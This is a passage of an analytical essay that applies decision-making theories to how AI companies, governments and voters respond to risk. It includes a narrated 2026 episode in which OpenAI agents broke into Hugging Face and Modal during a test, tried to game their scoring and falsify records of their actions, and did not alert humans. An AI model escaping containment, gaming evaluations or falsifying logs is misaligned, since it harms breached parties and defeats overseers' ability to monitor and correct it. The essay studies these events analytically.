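| Bargaining | Kennedy's closest advisers united behind it | Different advisers in the room |

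Allison thought the last of these very likely. If the crisis had come in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have been in the group and the military chiefs would have had more influence.

The accounts also lead to different forecasts. An account based on routines predicts that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval commander in the Pacific had received a war warning and several reports that Japan was destroying its codes. A rational actor would have moved the fleet out of the harbour and sent up air patrols, but the Navy behaved on 7 December 1941 as it had the day before. Allison also considered when countries surrender. A rational-agent model predicts that they do so once the costs of fighting exceed the benefits, but in all five wars he had examined, the losing side fought on past that point before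 surrendering.

### Can the rational account absorb the others?

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied that routines are themselves rational. Working out a fresh response to every problem would take too much time and effort, and large organisations couldn't coordinate without standard procedures. An analyst can therefore keep the rational-agent model and treat routines as limits on the agent's options.

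This works only for an analyst who knows the limits. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company values releasing a risky model at 40 and delaying it at 30. Removing one dangerous feature and releasing the rest would be worth 70, but the engineering department wrongly says that this can't be done, so the executive releases the model as it is. A rational-agent model predicts this choice if the analyst includes only the two options the executive believes are available. If the analyst adds the third, the model wrongly predicts that the executive will remove the feature. Krasner's reply therefore saves the theory, but a forecaster still has to find out what Allison wanted to know, which is how the organisation limits the options its leader considers.

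Krasner's other objections are stronger. Routines can't explain sharp breaks with the past, such as President Nixon's visit to China. Officials' positions don't reliably predict their views either. McNamara, for example, ran the Defense Department and opposed bombing. Above all, the president picks the officials, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss them. After a missile shot down an American plane during the crisis, Kennedy overruled an ExCom decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site. Krasner concluded that departments act independently mainly when the president isn't paying attention.

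Allison's comparison may also have been unfair to the rational-actor model. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that his rational actor faces no uncertainty, cares about a single period and barely considers how opponents will respond. A model without these simplifications might have explained more. Bendor and Hammond also dispute his pessimism about organisations, which can be more reliable than the people in them. If $n$ teams work independently on a problem and each has a chance $p$ of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. Three teams with a 50% chance each would solve it 87.5% of the time. An AI company with three separate safety teams could gain as much if the teams don't share the same blind spot.

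Bendor and Hammond's most useful point for a forecaster is that people may disagree because they want different things or because they hold different beliefs about how to get what they all want. They doubt that there was much real bargaining in the ExCom, whose members all wanted the missiles gone without a war. If a safety researcher and a chief executive disagree only about the odds of a disaster, a convincing test result should bring them closer to agreement. If they disagree about whose losses count, the same result may change nothing, and the forecaster needs to know which of them has the power to decide.

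The historical record has been a problem for all sides. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey a few days after announcing the blockade of Cuba, and the public didn't learn of this for years. Allison's rational account gave sensible reasons for refusing to trade those missiles for the Soviet ones in Cuba. The historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis fails to explain it.

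### The OpenAI board crisis as a test

On Friday 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's six-person board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board controlled the company and had the legal power to do this. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive the following week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

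This is hard to describe as the choice of a single actor, because OpenAI would have had to reverse its judgement of Altman in five days without learning much about him. Bargaining explains it better. The directors had votes, but the staff had skills that the company couldn't replace, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Bendor and Hammond had argued that superiors may need to bargain with subordinates who have powerful outside supporters. OpenAI's board was in that position and had few outside allies of its own.

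The case fits Allison's rule that "where you stand depends on where you sit" less well. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return, while holding the same job and board seat throughout. The explanation also relies on hindsight. On the Friday, a forecaster could have listed the players and their powers, but to predict the result they would have had to guess that nearly all the staff would threaten to leave together. Each signature made the threat more credible and made signing safer for the next person, so a slow start might have changed the result.

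A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous release and published its evidence. But it does show that forecasters can't assume a board could stop a company just because it has the legal power to.

### Deadlines and stress

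The board, the staff and Microsoft were all acting quickly and under pressure, but "pressure" may mean a short deadline, bodily stress, a threat to the organisation or a failing project that somebody has to defend. Evidence that one of these makes people take bigger risks is only weak evidence that the others do.

Studies disagree about how time pressure affects risk-taking. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports that in most studies time pressure made people more willing to gamble for gains. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, also found riskier choices under tight time limits. But the review also describes work by Martin Kocher and colleagues in which time pressure did not change people's caution about gains, and made them cautious about losses instead of willing to gamble. Kirchler, Andersson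 and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, compared more than 1,700 people who had either to answer within seven seconds or to wait before answering. Those in a hurry were more cautious about gains and gambled more over losses, while those who waited made less erratic choices. An analyst who uses a quantal response model could therefore assume more noise in decisions near a deadline, but has no good reason to assume more risk-taking.

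In experiments on bodily stress, volunteers usually hold a hand in ice water or give a speech to unfriendly judges, then choose between gambles. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 sets of results from 1,829 people in a 2016 meta-analysis and found that stress made choices slightly riskier and more reward-seeking, by 0.17 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average stressed person takes more risk than about 57% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

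Even this small effect is uncertain. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) tested 120 people on two days each and found no change. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) tested 75 people and found that stress changed their risk taking but not their dislike of unknown odds. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016) tested only 26 people and found that those who had been stressed gambled less for gains two hours later.

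Stress doesn't clearly make people impatient either. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 14 results on choices between money now and more money later. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. These results don't show that stress has an effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

Stress has a clearer effect on thinking. Another meta-analysis, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), found that it impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of looking at a problem. A stressed executive may therefore handle complicated options badly without being any more willing to take risks. None of these experiments resembles months of strain in a company, where people can sleep, ask for help or hand the decision to someone else.

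### When speed does little harm

Some people decide very well in seconds. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they rarely compared options. In about four fifths of the decisions, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type, thought of a response that usually worked, and acted. If there was time, commanders first imagined carrying out the response and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It resembles Simon's satisficing, except that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually a good one.

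The method's reliability depends on the decision-maker's experience. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 that people can trust it when a situation contains reliable cues and they have had long practice with prompt feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. Engineers who keep an AI service running get similar feedback, so a forecaster can expect them to handle an outage well, but not to have reliable intuitions about a catastrophe.

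### Threat and commitment

When an organisation feels threatened, what it does may matter more than how fast it acts. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that threats make organisations rigid. Leaders take in less information, rely on what they already believe and move decisions to the top, and the organisation falls back on the responses it has practised most. This helps when the threat is familiar, but when it is new, the organisation commits more firmly to the wrong response. They drew together earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, so their claim is better treated as a well-supported hypothesis than as a measured effect.

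Threat rigidity seems to contradict prospect theory, which predicts that people facing losses will gamble. For an AI developer, the two could predict the same behaviour. If the company's best-practised response is to release models quickly, a rival's breakthrough would make it release even faster, whether its leaders are gambling or just doing what they know. But if the company were offered an unfamiliar long shot, such as abandoning its main research method, prospect theory predicts that its leaders would be tempted, whereas threat rigidity predicts that they would refuse.

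Leaders may also persist because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. In an experiment Staw published in 1976, 240 business students played executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly. They gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million when someone else had made the first choice. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Allison similarly expected governments to continue programmes well after they stopped being worthwhile. For a forecaster, it matters whether the executive who approved an AI model also decides whether to withdraw it.

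### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then met privately. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the managers withdrew the objection.

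In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that engineers and managers following the rules had gradually changed what counted as safe. She had expected to confirm the common account, that managers knowingly risked lives because NASA wanted to keep to its schedule and Thiokol wanted to keep its contract. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for any damage. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that the seals still had a safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable, which made the next case look normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

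Vaughan's account, unlike the gambling account, explains why NASA had already postponed this flight several times, including the day before, because of trouble with a hatch and then strong winds. Managers who would risk anything for the schedule would have launched then. A disaster was also certain to harm NASA and Thiokol much more than another day's delay.

But not everyone had come to accept the damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months before the launch that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. The evening before the launch, he and others argued against it, and their managers overruled them. Gradual acceptance explains why the engineers' warning sounded weak to people who had seen the seals survive before, but it doesn't explain as well why Thiokol changed its advice within about half an hour. That looks more like a contractor giving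 way to its customer.

The engineers also presented their evidence poorly. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, the pattern became obvious. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Siddhartha Dalal and two fellow statisticians later estimated from the data available before the launch that the chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%.

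A rational-agent model can fit either account. If the managers believed the risk was tiny, launching maximised expected utility. The model takes that belief as given, while Vaughan explains where it came from. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles too, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigators drew on Vaughan's work, and this second case makes it harder to dismiss her account as fitting only one accident.

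### An AI company with repeated harmless incidents

Suppose a company's AI models repeatedly escape from test environments or ignore instructions, but nobody is seriously hurt and the company keeps releasing models. It may be gambling, it may have come to accept the incidents as normal, or it may have learned correctly that they are less dangerous than it feared.

| Account | Private estimates of the risk | Safety rules | If a delay would cost almost nothing |
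|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing gamble | Stay high | Stay strict on paper, with quiet exceptions | The company delays |
| Gradual acceptance | Fall after each harmless incident | Change to permit what has already happened | The company releases anyway |
| Sound learning | Depend on how many incidents there are as well as how they end | Tighten if incidents become more frequent or worse | The company delays if the total risk is still high |

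Gradual acceptance and sound learning are easy to confuse, because a harmless incident really is some evidence of safety. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that each incident has a 10% chance or a 1% chance of causing serious harm, which averages 5.5%. After ten harmless incidents, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9^{10}+0.99^{10}}\approx 28\%$$

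and the average risk per incident falls to about 3.5%. The company is right to worry less about any one incident. But if it used to have one incident a year and now has four, its chance of serious harm in a year has risen from 5.5% to about 12%. A company that has come to see the incidents as normal would notice the lower figure and miss the higher one. Its three safety teams wouldn't help much if all of them treated the same ten harmless incidents as proof of safety.

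The accounts also imply different remedies. A large fine should deter a company that is knowingly gambling, because it would lose more if the gamble failed. The fine would do less to deter a company that sincerely believes nothing will go wrong, because that company sees little chance of having to pay it. That company is more likely to change course if an outsider lays out the full record, including the tests in which nothing happened, as the commission did for the O-rings.

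Outsiders rarely see a developer's private risk estimates, but they can compare successive versions of its published safety rules, including those from before and after the incidents of 2026. If a company relaxes a rule soon after breaking it and offers no new evidence except that nobody was hurt, gradual acceptance is the most likely explanation.

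## How AI developers responded to the incidents of 2026

Comparing a company's rules before and after an incident is more useful if somebody predicted what would change. In October 2022 Nate Soares posted *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He pointed out that the world hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after the Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people. He expected a warning shot to achieve even less in AI, because the economic interests behind it are much stronger.

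Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in August 2024 that a company might not slow down or stop using its AIs even if it caught them trying to escape (*Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*). He imagined a company whose AIs already did most of its research, so switching them off would be very expensive. Staff who wanted to carry on could call the escape attempt a one-off and point to rivals who weren't stopping.

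Soares was mainly forecasting how governments would react, and Shlegeris how a developer would react, so one could be right and the other wrong.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February

Anthropic changed its safety commitments months before the summer's incidents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the company's scaling policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, partly because one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

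In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor at that level had strong safety measures, it would delay until it matched them. It made no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the most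 dangerous case in several race models.

A player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing even when the others hold back, so this isn't quite how such a player would behave. Anthropic's promises make more sense in a game where each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. The promises may also commit Anthropic to little. The company admitted that it would often not know enough to tell whether either situation applied.

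In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation as well as competition. It also said that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, citing a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Even a company with no rivals might have changed a policy that it expected to break. Simon's satisficer similarly lowers its standards when a search fails, although Anthropic says it rejected the easier course of defining the higher levels so that it could meet them. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by 8 July, or about once every five weeks.

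Leaders of AI companies already favoured slowing down together before the summer's incidents, so the incidents can't be what first led them to want this. At Davos in January, they said a joint slowdown would probably be better for everyone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

### The break-in and OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of the agents' hacking skills. According to Axios, they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

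METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research and published its findings in late August. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports their finding that most of the agents involved were trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. They weren't looking for the answers, which they could already work out. The investigators also found that agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and that a handful briefly considered alerting a human to misbehaviour but none did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

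Others blamed bad engineering. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for the test, contained the models poorly, and then described its failure in a way that advertised how powerful they were. The security specialist Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick was writing a month before METR's report, and weak containment explains how the agents got out but not the falsified records. Her practical point still holds after the later findings, though, because many AI rules don't cover the internal testing in which the incident began.

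OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of publication.

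OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. If a possible breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed total amount of computing power, it could therefore do about 83% as much of this work as before (100/120).

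Anthropic, meanwhile, had said on 14 August that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But OpenAI released its next model, Astra, on 3 September, less than a month after deciding on 7 August that the model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

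### From a staff petition to the chief executives

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

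The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they wanted to make one possible later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That is a sensible reason to sign if developers would hold back only when they trust each other to do the same. Signing also required little sacrifice, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

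Some individuals made greater sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but he did not resign.

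The chief executives followed on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

In the essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He proposed three steps:

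- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

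Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Zuckerberg said that each company should make its own technology safe and already had good reason to, because it faced "significant liability" for any harm. Huang said market forces were enough. Nvidia sells AI chips, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. Meta is harder to treat as a single actor, because its chief scientist had signed the July statement.

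### What governments did

The American government showed no wish to slow AI developers down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Later that month, President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon (2026) reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

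On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Zuckerberg and Huang could accept these terms without changing their minds about a slowdown, because an audit doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI.

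In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and, he wrote, had taken first steps towards voluntarily following the proposal's other principles.

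Soares's forecast about governments has therefore held up fairly well. By early December the federal government had a hotline with China, voluntary commitments and some deadlines, but no binding limit on how fast companies could develop AI. His title looks too strong as a description of the debate, since few people in 2022 would have expected the leaders of four rival companies to call for a slower pace on the same day.

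### Steps that cost something

A selfish company in a prisoner's dilemma would endorse a joint slowdown but wouldn't slow down alone. Petitions and endorsements therefore can't count as evidence against that explanation, and only sacrifices that a company makes without waiting for its rivals can. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point on the night of the endorsements when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He said that otherwise people would know they wanted regulation that suited them or were thinking of the elections.

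| Step | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some uses of its models in research | From July, with many still paused on 18 August | "Great cost and delays", in OpenAI's words |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Later training |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run | Still on hold on 18 August | Not published |
| OpenAI extends its monitoring | Ongoing | About 20% of the computing power monitored |
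| OpenAI puts off its stock-market listing | At least until 2027 | Later access to investors' money |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 11 days, until 1 October | Not published |
| Anthropic brings in embedded evaluators | Ongoing | Outsiders can see and report its failings |

The table leaves out several release delays that the government forced or requested, because they are no evidence of what companies would do unasked.

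Outsiders could easily have mistaken OpenAI's motive for its second training pause. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, so it looked like damage control. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported in October that the pause had ended on 1 October after 11 days, and that experimental models had got past a block on internet access. If those dates are right, the pause began about five days before the disclosure. The public didn't learn that the pause had ended until three weeks afterwards, from Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If rivals knew no more than the public did, they couldn't have matched the pause while it lasted.

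These steps are evidence against a crude model in which a company never slows down alone. They are weaker evidence against a model in which a selfish company counts its own losses carefully. Suppose another break-in would cost OpenAI 100 units in lawsuits and lost customers, and a short pause to repair its security cuts the chance of one from 20% to 10%. The pause saves OpenAI 10 units on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that, whatever rivals do. This is Zuckerberg's argument about liability, and it may explain most of the steps in the table.

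A joint pause may also have cost OpenAI unusually little, because any computing power it didn't use for training could, in principle, have served paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that when Altman raised the idea with his staff in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

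The delayed listing is harder to explain as a repair. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, but OpenAI may also have expected a poor price for its shares during a scandal. Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing its own listing. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern about AI was genuine, but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

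On Shlegeris's question, OpenAI did slow down, and it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the break-in. But that model was a research prototype OpenAI had never planned to sell, and the training pauses lasted weeks. Shlegeris's argument was about a company that would have to give up most of its research workforce, and no company has yet had to make that choice.

### How much slower AI development became

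In November METR published two measurements that help in judging how significant the pauses were. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it found that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 3.6 months.

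OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At that rate of doubling, a developer that made no progress for 25 days would have a model that could handle 23-hour tasks when it would otherwise have had one that could handle 27-hour tasks. The pauses probably delayed OpenAI by less than 25 days, because it continued some of its work. The postponed training run and the resources spent on monitoring could add to the delay, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to estimate by how much.

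The fast progress in October doesn't mean the September endorsements were empty. Amodei had written that "progress will still seem fast", and Altman had promised only that it would be slower than it otherwise could be. But almost any rate of progress is compatible with Altman's promise, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without its safeguards. A company that wanted outsiders to check could publish a target beforehand, for example that it wouldn't train a model above a certain size before a given date.

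METR's work at Anthropic is also evidence about whether evaluators are worth having, which Karpf doubts. He notes that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires banks to admit them, and he expects evaluators at AI companies either to depend on the industry's money or to leave for its much higher salaries. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. But METR said publicly in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, which an evaluator serving the company's interests would be unlikely to do. Anthropic had, however, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

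### Comparing the explanations

With very few assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma explains why leaders wanted a joint slowdown in January, why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February, and why more than a thousand employees asked the government to act instead of asking their employers. It doesn't explain the positions of Zuckerberg and Huang, since every player in that game would prefer joint restraint to a race. They presumably think the danger is smaller, or expect to lose more from a slowdown. The model must also include private losses to explain OpenAI's pauses.

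A wish to pre-empt regulation better explains the timing of the September endorsements. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says that it supports mandatory national safety requirements.

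The explanation fits Anthropic less well. By November Trump had made clear that he planned no crackdown, so a company that only wanted to avoid one could have gone quiet. But Amodei argued that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Karpf would reply that Amodei's earlier proposals all benefited Anthropic, since a rule that makes everyone adopt its existing practices costs its rivals more. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a law that would cost it more than its rivals.

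If the companies were learning from evidence, their new safeguards should match what went wrong. OpenAI's safeguards mostly do. It isolated its test environments, monitored runs that it had previously left out and cut off internet access. Amodei also gave a reason for slowing down that depends on learning from evidence. He wrote that extra time in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that developers can learn a great deal from current models.

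Learning doesn't explain why Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, when it already knew about the break-in and its own incidents. In September, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He may have learned something new from METR's findings, which came out in between, but Anthropic's first step was to admit evaluators rather than stop any training.

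Alarm is the hardest explanation to separate from learning, because the most frightening details in METR's report were also new information. Altman had described his reaction to the July breach as visceral. Fear alone would not explain why OpenAI's safeguards were so specific, but it may have made people act on warnings they had heard for years. If so, the caution should fade during a long period without incidents. OpenAI said when it announced its September pause that it expected to "hit pause" again, but it would have to do so after a less dramatic discovery to show that its caution had lasted.

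Reputation probably mattered most among researchers. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that without a pause even more researchers would have left. Amodei describes using the same pressure deliberately, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits may name a practice to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set its example, which pushes others to race too.

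Concern for reputation also seems to explain the nine hours of endorsements. Once Amodei and Musk had spoken, Altman and Hassabis had less to lose by agreeing, and their silence would have been more noticeable. But a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have announced the September pause on the day it began.

A prisoner's dilemma with private losses and some learning fits most of what the companies did. Reputation and the threat of regulation better explain when they spoke. The audits due to begin by 31 December could help test these explanations. A company that mainly wants to head off regulation is likely to choose an auditor with little access and oppose any law making audits compulsory. One that worries about losing its researchers is likely to choose an auditor they respect and publish the results. One that learned from what happened in July is likely to open its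 internal test environments to the auditor, even though its customers will never see them.

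## How the public responds

AI companies need to fear regulation only if voters would punish politicians who refuse it. But a rational-agent model predicts that most voters won't bother to find out how dangerous AI is. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 that one vote almost never decides an election, so learning about the issues takes a voter more effort than it is worth.

### When ignorance pays

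Take a voter choosing between two candidates with different AI policies. The better policy would be worth $10,000 to her, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Ten hours of reading would cost her $200 in time and raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 50% to 80%. In dollars, the reading is worth

$$0.3\times\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\times 10{,}000=0.0003$$

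or three hundredths of a cent. Higher stakes barely help. If the better policy would save her life, and she values her life at $10 million, the reading is worth 30 cents. Economists call her decision not to read rational ignorance.

The result depends heavily on her being selfish. A policy worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people is worth $3 trillion in total. If she cares about a stranger's gain only 1% as much as her own, the policy is worth about $30 billion to her, and the reading is worth $900. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this kind of calculation in 2007 to argue that voting can be rational for people who care about others. Rational ignorance is therefore a prediction about selfish voters, and it depends on the thick version of rationality.

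Downs explains why people know little, but not why they hold firm opinions anyway. The economist Bryan Caplan offered an explanation in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), which he calls rational irrationality. Some beliefs are pleasant or popular with one's friends, and a voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about them. If believing that experts have AI under control makes her even slightly happier, she has no selfish reason to check. A false belief can do her more harm when she has to act on it herself. A student who wrongly believes that AI will never replace translators could waste years of training, so Caplan's model predicts that people will think harder about AI's effect on their own careers than about its effect on humanity.

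The model doesn't specify which belief people will find pleasant. Some enjoy reassurance, while others enjoy being the one who predicted disaster, so forecasters have to state which belief they assume is pleasant before seeing the polls.

### From voters to laboratory staff

AI risk fits this account well, because an ordinary person's opinion of it has no effect on the outcome. Whether they take the risk seriously may depend on whether doing so makes them sound clever or unhinged. Someone who owns a few Nvidia shares has a small financial reason to dismiss the danger, and a small reason is enough when holding the belief does them no harm.

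The argument also applies to people who build AI. Suppose one employee's work raises the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. An employee who counts only their own life, and values it at $10 million, expects to lose $100, far less than a salary. An employee who counts everyone's life expects to cause 80,000 deaths. Both have the same information, so ignorance can't explain the difference. The selfish employee may know the risk and not care, or may find it more comfortable to treat it as zero.

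By contrast, a chief executive's decisions could noticeably change the risk, and false comfort could get them killed. The model therefore predicts that leaders will either hold more accurate beliefs than their staff or knowingly take the risk.

The evidence about staff is weak, because people gave up little by signing the July petition and we can infer little about other staff from Jacob Coxon's resignation. A better test would be to record people's risk estimates before they join a company and again after they receive shares. If they believe what is comfortable, their estimates should fall more than those of equally well-informed people who turned the job down.

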